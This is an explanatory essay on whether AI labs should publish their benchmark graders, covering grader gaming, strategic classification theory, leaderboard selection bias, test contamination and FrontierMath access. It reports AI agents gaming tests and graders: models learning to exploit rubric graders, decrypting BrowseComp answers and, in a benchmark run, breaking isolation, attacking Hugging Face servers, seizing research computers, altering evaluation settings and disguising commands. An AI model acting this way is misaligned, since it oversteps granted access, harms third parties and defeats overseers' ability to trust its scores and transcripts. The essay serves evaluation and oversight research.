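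A set of 50 tasks is enough to catch large problems but gives only a rough estimate of how often a model fails. If a model passes 45 of the 50, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 79% to 96%. A hospital would need about 300 cases to tell reliably whether its patient chatbot fails 5% or 10% of the time.

These guides explain how to build a grader, but they do not include the graders that labs use to produce their own scores. OpenAI disclosed more for HealthBench, publishing its 5,000 health conversations and the rubrics physicians wrote for them. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the test, and a hospital could apply similar criteria to its patients' questions.

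Anyone who copies a grader also copies its faults. For example, a hospital that used HealthBench's rubrics without OpenAI's adjustment for length might choose GPT-5.6 Terra over GPT-6 Astra only because Terra's answers are longer. The hospital therefore needs to know the corrections as well as the rubrics.

A firm can also change the rule to suit its own risks. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, worked with Artificial Analysis on a new version of its test of legal work. Three judges grade each document against a rubric, and the test also compares the document with the source files. A document gets no credit if it contains a material fabrication, even if it meets every criterion. This suits law, where one invented precedent can do more damage than several omissions. Firms in other fields might prefer a milder penalty, but they can't make that choice if they don't know what rule the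 lab used.

### Averages and undue trust

Critics of this argument can point out that an average score is a poor guide to any one answer. In Anthropic's illustration, a model might succeed in 90% of attempts at one task and 50% at another, and the average of 70% would match neither rate. A published procedure that looks rigorous may also do harm, since people who read that experts validated the grader may feel they no longer need to check. The experiments on accuracy figures and citations make that worry plausible.

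Users already see the labs' scores, which are reassuring enough without details of the procedure. The details give them some reasons for doubt, such as a rule that rewards guessing or a grader that ignores citations. They can also show users which answers to check. Suppose a model gives a law firm 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and the firm has time to check 20. Checking at random will find two of the errors on average. But if six of the errors are among the 20 answers about case law, and the firm knows the model is weak in that area, it can check those 20 and find all six. Artificial Analysis provides some of this information by breaking down its results by field, including law and health.

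This reply holds only for details that someone can act on. A sentence in a system card about "rigorous expert validation" would probably increase trust without improving anyone's checks. A link to a good source beside each answer is likely to help ordinary users more than any description of how the lab grades answers. Published details are more likely to help users through the companies that build products on the lab's models. Those companies could read the details and build the checks into their products, which would protect people who have never heard of a system card.

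## How a published grader can be gamed

Gaming a grader means raising a score without raising the ability it should measure, and fear of this is a main argument against publishing graders. If a lab reveals that its grader for legal answers ignores citations, for example, a developer who wants a higher score can neglect their accuracy without losing points. A law firm can use the same information to decide what to check.

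### The wrong answers that a grader accepts

Publishing a grader helps a cheat only if the grader accepts some wrong answers and reading it makes them easier to find. The test code for the sorting function tries only one list, so anyone who reads it can write a program that passes without sorting anything. Few people would write such a program by chance. Reading the short program that compares "180 minutes" with "3 hours" hardly helps a cheat, because that program does not contain the answer key.

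The false acceptance rate is a poor measure of how easily a grader can be gamed. Labs usually measure it on answers from models that were trying to be right, while someone gaming the grader looks for wrong answers that it accepts. Suppose a model can solve 40% of the questions on a test, and the grader never rejects a right answer and accepts 2% of ordinary wrong ones. The model scores 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 41.2%. If its developer then finds a style of wrong answer that the same grader accepts half the time, the score rises to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 70%. A reader who corrects that score with the published error rate of 2% will greatly overestimate how many questions the model can solve.

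The table ranks the kinds of grader from the least room for gaming to the most. The order of the middle rows is debatable.

| Grader | Wrong answers it accepts | What a cheat gains from reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checker | Proofs that exploit a bug, or that prove a mistranslated statement | Very little |
| Exact match | Few, mostly where the key itself is wrong | Very little without the key |
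| Expert with a rubric | Answers that meet every criterion but fail in some other way | A list of what to include, though trying out many answers on experts is slow and expensive |
| Test code | Programs that behave correctly only where somebody thought to test | The exact cases to satisfy |
| Model grader | Answers that miss the point but have features the model favours | The prompt, and the chance to try thousands of answers cheaply |

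### Announcing a rule to people who can respond

Computer scientists have a model of what happens when somebody announces a rule and the people it judges adapt to it. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described it as a game between two players. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects. Contestant sees the rule and can change its input, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth +1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant changes a rejected input $x$ into an acceptable one $y$ whenever

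$$c(x,y) < 2.$$

Jury wants its decisions to match the truth about the original inputs, before anyone changed them.

In their example, a school notices that children from homes with many books do well. It wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 100 books to a family. If the school announces that it requires 101 books, almost every family will buy enough to qualify. If it announces 200, only the families it wants, those that already own more than 100, will find it worthwhile to buy the rest. The rule works even though everyone knows it. But a family with 120 books, which already deserved a place, has to buy 80 more.

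Hardt and colleagues proved that Jury can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change is "separable", meaning that it splits into one part that depends on the starting point and another that depends on the end point. For costs in general, finding even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A later paper, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about rules that are only locally optimal.

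The result assumes that Contestant's changes never improve its true quality and that Jury knows how much money or effort they take. The second assumption is hard to satisfy for AI tests. Books have a price, but once somebody has found a trick that fools a model grader, using it may take no money or effort, and it may work equally well for strong and weak models. In that case, no pass mark separates the two groups, and the grader itself needs repair.

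Hiding the rule also causes problems. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) used 20,222 records from a lending website to simulate borrowers who had to guess a lender's secret rule from other people's results. The lender had raised its threshold for approval because it assumed borrowers would respond to the real rule. When they responded to a wrong guess, the lender's error rate was about nine percentage points higher than under an open rule. It was still about four points higher when each borrower had seen 4,096 other decisions. Some creditworthy borrowers missed the higher threshold because they did not know what it was, and one spoiled a good application by changing it.

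An AI test can go wrong in the same way. A model that answers "180 minutes" because nobody told it to answer in hours loses a point it deserved. Ghalme and colleagues also found that secrecy sometimes reduced the error, so their result does not always favour openness. It applies to an evaluator who hides a rule designed for people who know it.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

An evaluator can also publish everything except the outcome of a random draw. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two equal groups, one qualified and one not. An unqualified person can pass for a qualified one at a cost of 0.5, and acceptance is worth 1. Under any rule that doesn't use randomness, the evaluator treats both groups alike and is right half the time. If it instead announces that it will accept everyone who looks qualified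 and half of those who don't, faking raises the chance of acceptance by only 0.5. That gain is no more than the cost, so nobody fakes. The evaluator is then right about all of the qualified group and half of the unqualified group, or 75% of the total.

Braverman and Garg proved a more general result about efficiency, which they define as accuracy minus the burden on qualified people of adapting to the rule. Under fairly mild conditions on the burden of adapting, some random rule achieves the highest possible efficiency and gives nobody a reason to manipulate.

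A lab could apply the idea by having experts check a random fifth of the answers that a model grader accepts, and taking off four points for each fake. A fake answer then earns one point with probability 0.8 and loses four with probability 0.2, so on average it earns

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 4 = 0.$$

The lab can publish the grader, the share of answers that experts check, and the penalty for a fake answer. It only needs to hide which answers the experts will check. This works only if the experts can recognize a fake.

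The weakness is that the evaluator must keep paying for expert checks even after nobody cheats. The checks then look like a waste of money, but quietly dropping them makes cheating profitable again. Braverman and Garg proved that the temptation to drop them exists for every random rule in their model that is more accurate than the best fixed rule. Their model also measures people on a single scale, while most AI tests measure several things at once.

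### Hiding the weights

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, studied an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks, each measured separately. Some workers find the first task easier and others the second, and only the worker knows which. If the employer publishes the pay rates and pays in proportion to results, it cannot get both kinds of worker to do both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task pays more. A cautious worker then does some of each as insurance.

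Suppose an index of AI models combines programming and writing, with weights of 80% and 20%, and a coin toss decides which subject gets the larger weight. For the same money, a lab can gain 11 points in programming or 10 in writing. If it spends everything on programming, its score rises by 8.8 or 2.2 points, an average of 5.5. If it splits the money equally, its score rises by 5.4 or 5.1, an average of 5.25. A cautious lab will split the money despite the slightly lower average. If programming were twice as easy to improve as writing, splitting would reduce the lab's average gain by a quarter, and it might prefer to risk spending everything on programming.

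Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy beats every open scheme of this kind in some settings, for example when the worker only slightly prefers one task. An open scheme does better if the employer already knows which task is easier, if balanced effort isn't valuable enough, or if the worker doesn't mind risk much. The last condition weakens the case for secrecy in AI. First place on a ranking brings far more attention than fourth, so a lab may welcome a gamble, especially if it can enter several models and leave out the ones that score badly.

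### When a published rule leads to improvement

In the school example, the effort that families spend on books is wasted. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for effort that makes people better at what the test measures. In their example, a student can study, cheat on the test or copy the homework. In one version, a unit of effort adds 3 to the test score if spent cheating, 3 to the homework score if spent copying, and 2 to each score if spent studying.

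If only the test counts, cheating is the better choice. If both count equally, studying adds 4 in total and either form of cheating adds 3, so the student studies. The general condition for this example is

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \ge 1.$$

The left side is the effort a student would need to get the same two scores by cheating on the test and copying the homework. If cheating and copying added 5 each, that effort would be only 0.8 of a unit, and no choice of weights would make the student spend all their time studying.

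The same reasoning supports grading AI models in several published ways. A trick that satisfies test code doesn't satisfy an expert who reads the program, while real skill helps with both. A developer who knows both graders can see that building skill is the better use of effort. But Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects each measure, and new tricks keep changing those effects.

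Repeated tests also favour improvement, because skill lasts. In *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026), people never choose to improve if

$$(1-\beta\gamma)\,c^+ > c^-,$$

where $c^+$ and $c^-$ are the unit costs of improving and of gaming, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fractions for how much people value the future and how much of an improvement they keep. If both fractions are 0.9, improvement is possible to encourage even when it costs five times as much as gaming. In a single test, it would have to cost no more than gaming. The temptation also depends on position. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) predicts that people close to the pass mark will choose cheap, uncertain manipulation. A lab whose model is just short of first place is in that position.

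Truong and colleagues apply several of these theories to AI benchmarks and conclude that most of them favour some secrecy or randomness, which supports their proposal to keep questions private. They add that the answer depends on whether developers respond by gaming the benchmark or by improving their models. The theories don't settle which developers will do, so that has to be determined from evidence about how developers and models behave.

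### Developers who publish their best attempt

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. A statistical formula turns the votes into a rating for each model. Because the public does the grading, companies have no grader code to read. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies still had an advantage because they could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's rating. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March 2025.

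Such a choice raises the rating even if all the versions are equally good, because every rating contains some luck. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard error $\sigma$ around a true level $\mu$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best of 27}] \approx \mu + 2.0\,\sigma.$$

Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, the standard error $\sigma$ is roughly 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good versions would be rated about 22 points too high.

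Arena, which runs the website, replied that the two margins overlap, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is correct, but a company that picks the best of many results is exploiting that noise. Arena's stronger objection is that the gains in the paper's simulation depend on how much variation the researchers chose to simulate. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes come in. This fits the formula, since more votes make $\sigma$ smaller.

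Part of the gain can also be real. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, the ratings were 1097 and 1059. If voters truly preferred the first, its developer was right to release it. Arena argues that helping companies find their best model is what a good benchmark should do. It is still unfair to compare one company's best of 27 with another's only attempt. (Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same ranking.)

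They also trained models on questions from Arena. When these made up 70% of the training data, the models' success rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a model as the grader, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote. The result is better evidence that a model can learn the style of one test without improving much in general.

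Private testing gave companies an advantage because readers didn't know how many versions had been tried. A reader who knows that a company tried 27 can discount the winner's rating. Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every result and limit each company to, for example, three versions at a time. The highest rating among three equally good versions is on average only 0.85 standard errors too high, or about 9 points in the example above. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private versions, but Arena marks a rating as preliminary until enough people have voted after the release. Those votes are free of the selection bias because the company chose its version before they were cast.

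The same arithmetic applies to a lab that tries 27 prompts on a benchmark and reports the best score. The lab would reveal this by publishing the number of attempts, but not by publishing the grader alone.

### Models that learn the grader's flaws

A model can game a grader that neither it nor its developer has read. If the grader rewards a certain kind of wrong answer, reinforcement learning makes the model give that kind of answer more often. Keeping the grader private doesn't prevent this, because the model can learn to exploit the grader's flaws from the scores it receives in training.

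Model graders have many flaws that can be exploited. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that answers without substance can earn rewards, even when the grader has the reference answer. Larger graders were not always more robust than mid-sized ones, and asking the grader to reason step by step did not reliably help. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that graders also favor flattery, self-praise and length.

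*Rubric Dropout* (2026) studied long training runs against a fixed rubric and a fixed grader, and measured quality with a separate score that wasn't used in training. Both scores rose at first, but then the separate score fell while the training score kept improving. On the hard version of HealthBench, the gap between the two grew from 29% to as much as 44%. On a set of research questions, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak. A grader that was merely too generous would not explain this pattern, because it would have raised all the scores by a similar amount.

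Better graders reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a panel of three frontier models checked the training grader's work. A stronger training grader gave much less credit for criteria that the panel thought the answer had not met. But even strong graders preferred the trained model's answers when they followed the rubric, while graders without a rubric preferred the answers from before training. The rubric left out important ways an answer can be bad, so graders could not catch them by applying it more carefully.

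*Rubric Dropout* proposes a remedy similar to Braverman and Garg's. At every training step, the software removes a random part of the rubric before scoring, so the model can't rely on one template that satisfies the same criteria every time. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair the rubric before training starts. Both methods can be used with a public rubric.

Adding another grader can also catch gaming that the first one misses. *EvilGenie* (2025) used language models to detect programs that cheated on the test code of programming contests. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one legitimate program and, as far as the researchers know, missed no cheats. They warn that contest problems are probably easy cases and cite work in which such graders did considerably worse on SWE-bench than on contest-style problems.

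The main danger of publishing a grader is that developers will train their models on the same grader that later scores them. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) shows how naturally this can happen. SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, has a public grading prompt. The researchers used that prompt, with the same version of GPT-4o, both to reward their model in training and to score it on SimpleQA. They disclose this and also report results on AA-Omniscience, using a different grader. But any flaw in the SimpleQA grader that the model learned to exploit in training would also have raised its SimpleQA score. The researchers warn that weaker graders may pass long, wrong answers.

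This is a good reason to keep one model grader secret for final tests. But the protection may be limited, because model graders tend to make the same mistakes, as Gupta and Joshi report. A model that has learned to score well with one grader may therefore score well with a secret one too.

### Secrecy as a defence

Security engineers have long argued about whether to hide how a system works. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captures a full description of it, so that only the key has to be secret. Too many people know the method for it to stay hidden, and an army may need years to replace it, whereas it can change a key in minutes.

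By this principle, a grader that works only while nobody understands it is already weak. Former employees and contractors may know how it works, and AI agents have searched for a hidden scoring method during a test. Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution" because outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. The lab is the chief insider for its own grader, because it has more reason than anyone to want a high score on its own test and can read the grader even when the public can't. Hiding the grader keeps competitors from gaming it, but also keeps outsiders from noticing if the lab does.

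Publication also leads to repairs. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* described the flaws and a retrained grader that is much less vulnerable to them, and the researchers promised to release the training data so that others could retrain their own graders. They acknowledge that a public description could help people exploit the flaws but consider it necessary for building better graders. A common compromise in security is to tell the maintainer first and publish the details after the repair. OpenAI took the first step when it sent its improved check to the maintainer of SEC-bench Pro.

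The analogy with ciphers is limited because a good cipher leaves an attacker without the key almost no way to break it, while nobody has yet built a model grader without exploitable flaws. Flaws can also take a long time to fix, as they did in SWE-bench Verified. A lab that publishes a weak grader and keeps using it for years may expose it to gaming without getting its flaws fixed.

A lab can reduce this risk by publishing its grader together with a model's score. The model's answers already exist by then, so nobody can use the grader to game that score. Someone could still use it to game the next model's score, but the lab can change the grader before then. It can also keep part of the process secret, such as which randomly chosen answers experts will check, and make a new selection for each test. These steps don't fix a bad grader, but they let outsiders look for its faults while people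 are still interested in the score.

### A checker with nothing to hide

The limiting case of a published grader is the check on the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026, which Lean's community certified the day after its release. Everyone had the claim, the proof and the checking programs. Even after studying all of them, a cheat would have had no practical way to pass off a false proof without finding a bug that several independent checkers share. The procedure didn't rely on a secret answer key, and it became more trustworthy with every person who ran it.

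Readers still have to check that the formal statement says what mathematicians mean. The hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, $\zeta(s)$. In words close to those of a formal statement, it says that for every complex number $s$ other than 1,

$$\zeta(s) = 0 \ \text{ and } \ s \notin \{-2,-4,-6,\dots\} \ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose somebody had added the condition that the real part of $s$ is greater than 1. The zeta function has no zeros there, so the new statement would be trivially true, and Lean would correctly accept a short proof of it. A mathematician therefore has to check the statement, the definition of $\zeta$, and any extra assumptions the proof relies on. But they don't have to read all 17 million lines, because Lean checks the rest.

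Most answers have no such checker because nobody can write down in a formal language what would make them right, though this is possible for some software. For example, a specification for a sorting function might require only that the output be in order. A proof checker could then confirm that a program meets it for every input, but a program that always returns an empty list would also pass. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Publishing the specification gives others a chance to notice the omission before a model exploits it.

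No comparable specification exists for good medical advice or a persuasive legal argument. A rubric is the nearest substitute, but it always leaves something out. Even in the pump question, a proof checker could confirm that 900 divided by 5 is 180, but not that the tank started empty, which the answer also depends on.

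## How test questions and answer keys leak

Most tests are useful only if the model has not already seen the questions and answers. Proof checkers are an exception, since they work just as well when everybody has seen the problem. Questions and answer keys can leak through four channels, and a lab that publishes nothing closes at most one of them.

| Channel | What opens it | What stays open if the lab publishes nothing |
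|---|---|---|
| Public pages that end up in training data | Published questions, answer keys or transcripts | Answers that were public before anyone wrote the test |
| Prompts sent to a lab's servers | Any outside test of a model that runs on its developer's computers | The whole channel |
| Funding or partnership | A private agreement to share questions or keys | The whole channel |
| Agents that search during the test | Published questions, keys or grading code | Internet access, and flaws in the tester's own security |

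### How much a leak adds to a score

Let $c$ be the share of questions that have leaked, $p$ the model's score on unseen questions, and $m$ its score on leaked ones. Then

$$\text{observed score} = (1-c)\,p + c\,m.$$

Suppose a share c = 20% of the questions have leaked, and a model scores p = 50% on unseen questions and m = 95% on leaked ones. Its overall score is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 95% = 59%, so the leak adds $c(m-p)$, or nine points. A stronger model that scores 90% on unseen questions and 95% on leaked ones would gain only one point, so contamination narrows the measured gap between weak and strong models.

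A small drop in a model's score on new questions is poor evidence that the original test hasn't leaked. If a model solves 95% of unseen questions and 99% of leaked ones, leaking the whole test would raise its score by only four points.

Researchers usually measure the effect by comparing models' scores on old questions and newly written ones. Truong and colleagues cite an early, extreme case in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. Later differences are smaller. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, but many frontier models lost very little. These models already solved nearly all such problems, so a leak could not have raised their scores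 much.

*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics competitions as soon as the organizers released the problems. It found strong signs of contamination on AIME 2024, an American school competition that many labs had used as a benchmark, though the best models also did well on new and harder competitions. Chen and colleagues found that four models scored 6 to 14 points lower on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, when its projects were disguised.

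Small tests can't detect leaks of this size. A tester would need nearly 500 old questions and as many new ones to have an 80% chance of detecting the nine-point gap in the example.

### Public pages and training data

Labs collect much of their training text by crawling the web, so a question posted with its answer may end up in the next model's training data. So may published transcripts and test code that serves as an answer key. Labs can describe their verification method, or publish a model grader's prompt with the reference answers left blank, without revealing any answers.

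Epoch AI publishes 12 of the original 350 problems in its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, along with logs of models' attempts, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. It does this so that readers can see how the test works, including the prompt, the tools and the limit of a million tokens per problem. Epoch normally reports scores on the private problems only, so a leak of the 12 public ones doesn't affect those scores.

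Keeping a question private does not help if its answer is already public, as the SWE-bench repairs were. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a subtler case. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved a problem that no model had solved before, apparently by using a 2011 preprint to skip much of the intended work. The mathematician who wrote the problem didn't know about the preprint. It would be harsh to call this cheating, since Epoch allows web searches on this test and a human mathematician would also look for earlier papers, but the problem did not measure what its author intended.

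### Questions that pass through a lab's servers

An outsider who tests a commercial model normally sends an exact copy of every question to the company that runs the model. Truong and colleagues say that the company may log these prompts, and that the questions may then contaminate later tests. They contrast this with the SAT, an American college admission test, whose takers can remember and pass on only a little of the test.

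The answer key usually stays with the tester. But the prompt for a model grader normally includes the reference answer, so a tester who uses a lab's model as the grader sends that lab the key. The lab can promise not to store these prompts or train on them, but the tester has no easy way to check.

Testers can avoid the problem if the developer lets anyone download the model. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on servers run by another company, Fireworks, "for data security". The model did as well on public benchmarks there as on DeepSeek's own servers. But Fireworks returned so many errors that Epoch used a random sample of 100 of the 290 problems, which makes the margin of error about 1.7 times as large. Most of the leading models can't be downloaded, so a tester has to send the questions to the developer or use the kind of secure computing described in the section on confidential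 checks.

Even held-out problems reach the developer when a model is tested on the developer's servers. For *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, including on 20 problems it had not previously shared with OpenAI. This sent the problems to OpenAI's servers. There is no evidence that OpenAI looked at them or used them for training, but from then on their secrecy depended partly on OpenAI's conduct.

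### What OpenAI could see of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is also the best-documented case of a lab with privileged access to a test. When Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved less than 2% of its problems. OpenAI unveiled its o3 model the next month with a score of just over 25%. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that the public learned this only on the day OpenAI unveiled o3.

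Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms of Epoch's arrangement with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It had access to the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

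Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI. It asked before the announcement in November but received permission only ahead of o3's unveiling. It then added OpenAI's role to its paper, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them until January 2025, after one of its contractors complained on the forum LessWrong that mathematicians had written problems without knowing about OpenAI's role. Epoch conceded that its contract with OpenAI had never stopped it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying.

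Replying to that complaint, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch's Tamay Besiroglu wrote that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI had seen most of the answers, but its employees had publicly described the test as "strongly held out", which most readers would take to mean that it had not seen them. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder reported him as saying that Epoch couldn't vouch for the score until it had tested the model on the held-out problems.

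Epoch later tested the public version of o3 and got a lower score. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that it came third, behind o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%. Contamination is a poor explanation for the gap, since a model that had memorized the answers should have done well on Epoch's test too. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power. OpenAI had also used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290.

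The held-out problems allow a more direct check. By 2026, OpenAI could see all 290 private problems in the main set, Tiers 1–3, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest set, it had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, while Epoch AI had withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. The GPT-5 Pro results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and count every problem the model solved at least once.

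| Model and set | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what a leak would produce. The ten-point gap on Tiers 1–3 is in the direction a leak would produce. If it were real, and the model scored 95% on leaked problems, the formula would imply that about a fifth of the shared problems had leaked into its training. But that set had only 53 held-out problems, so the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −5 to 25 points. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

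The comparison has other weaknesses. The problems Epoch held out in Tier 4 may by chance be easier, which would hide a leak. Testing another company's model on the same two groups would help show whether they are, since that company had access to neither group. On Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had the held-out problems without their solutions, so it could in principle have worked out the answers itself.

All these results also come from the first version of the benchmark, which had many errors. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, or 42% of the total. Some of these errors could be evidence of a leak, because a model that gave the same wrong answer as the key may have seen the key. Epoch could check whether OpenAI's models did this more often on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

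There is no good evidence that OpenAI trained on FrontierMath, although a modest benefit is possible. Access can help a lab even if it keeps a promise not to train on the problems. A lab that knows 237 solutions can try several harnesses or versions of a model and submit the one that does best, as companies did on Chatbot Arena. The clearer damage was to trust, and Epoch could have avoided much of it by publishing the terms of access at the start, without revealing any problems. When xAI later paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, Epoch disclosed the payment and said it had signed no nondisclosure agreement.

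### Agents that look for answers during a test

A model that uses tools can find answers that it never saw in training. When the makers of SWE-Bench Pro V2 blocked GitHub, for example, a frontier model solved only 68% of the tasks that it had earlier passed by copying the original repair. In the terms of the formula, $m$ was 100% and $p$ roughly 68% for those tasks. (Some of the drop may be chance, since a model that succeeds once may fail on a second attempt.)

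In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was running them on ExploitGym, a public benchmark in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had cut the agents off from the internet and meant to keep most of them apart from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

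By then, the agents could already compute the flag for any task, because they had worked out how from public information within hours of making contact. But they had read in the benchmark's paper that the grader checks whether an agent exploited the intended flaw, and they expected it to disqualify them. METR concludes that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the grader worked rather than to steal answer keys.

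The agents spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI's internal grader did not have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that this grader did not check how an agent had obtained the flag, so an agent that submitted the computed flag would have passed. The internal grader was therefore easier to cheat than the published one.

This case supports both sides of the publication debate. Public code made the flags computable, which is a real drawback of publishing a grader that also reveals its answer key. But many of the agents that began looking for ways to cheat had been given impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. Outside audits can find impossible tasks, as they did in SWE-bench, and removing them would give agents one less reason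 to cheat.

The agents also reached private material. Some running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. On July 19, agents gained control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. Five of these agents changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026).

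The evidence for July 19 comes from OpenAI alone, because METR's investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 transcripts, because the transcripts were so long. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their commands, all on a small scale, so the transcripts were not fully reliable. Anyone who publishes transcripts as evidence of a fair test therefore needs a separate record of what the agent did.

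Other companies have the same problem as OpenAI. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents in which agents at major AI companies cheated or misbehaved.

Keeping questions secret can still be worthwhile. These agents were running with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI was not monitoring them with the system it uses for much of its other work. OpenAI estimates that the current version of that system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In later tests, the instructions and harness from ChatGPT made attacks on infrastructure over 100 times rarer. But a lab that relies on secrecy has to protect it, including from the model it is testing, and that protection can fail. A lab that reports a score on private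 questions should also say how it checked that the model didn't find them.

### Canary strings, encryption and new questions

Benchmark makers have three common ways to limit leaks, and each works against different channels.

A canary string is a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in each of its files. Developers can search their training data for the code and delete any file that contains it. The code also helps detect leaks, because a model that can reproduce it has probably trained on a page that contained it. However, that page may only have discussed the benchmark, and the code doesn't help if somebody copies a question into a forum post without it.

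Canary strings also depend on developers to filter their data properly. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tasks, carries one, but OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 said that parts of the collection had still ended up in the training data by accident. OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results, so the leak did not inflate a published score.

Encrypting a published test file stops crawlers from reading it, which protects against accidental training. But testers need to decrypt the file, and the makers often publish the key with it. OpenAI did this with BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Anthropic reported in *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) that its model had twice worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. On a few other problems, the model found answers printed in researchers' papers.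 The test has 1,266 problems, so the effect on the score was under one percentage point. A key that testers have to request would be safer, though anyone who receives it could still leak the answers.

Replacing the questions is the best protection against leaks through training, because a model can't have memorized a question that nobody had written when its training ended. *MathArena* takes its problems from competitions, which supply new ones every year at no cost to the tester. Testers can also vary an old question. After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a FrontierMath problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too, so it probably hadn't only remembered an answer.

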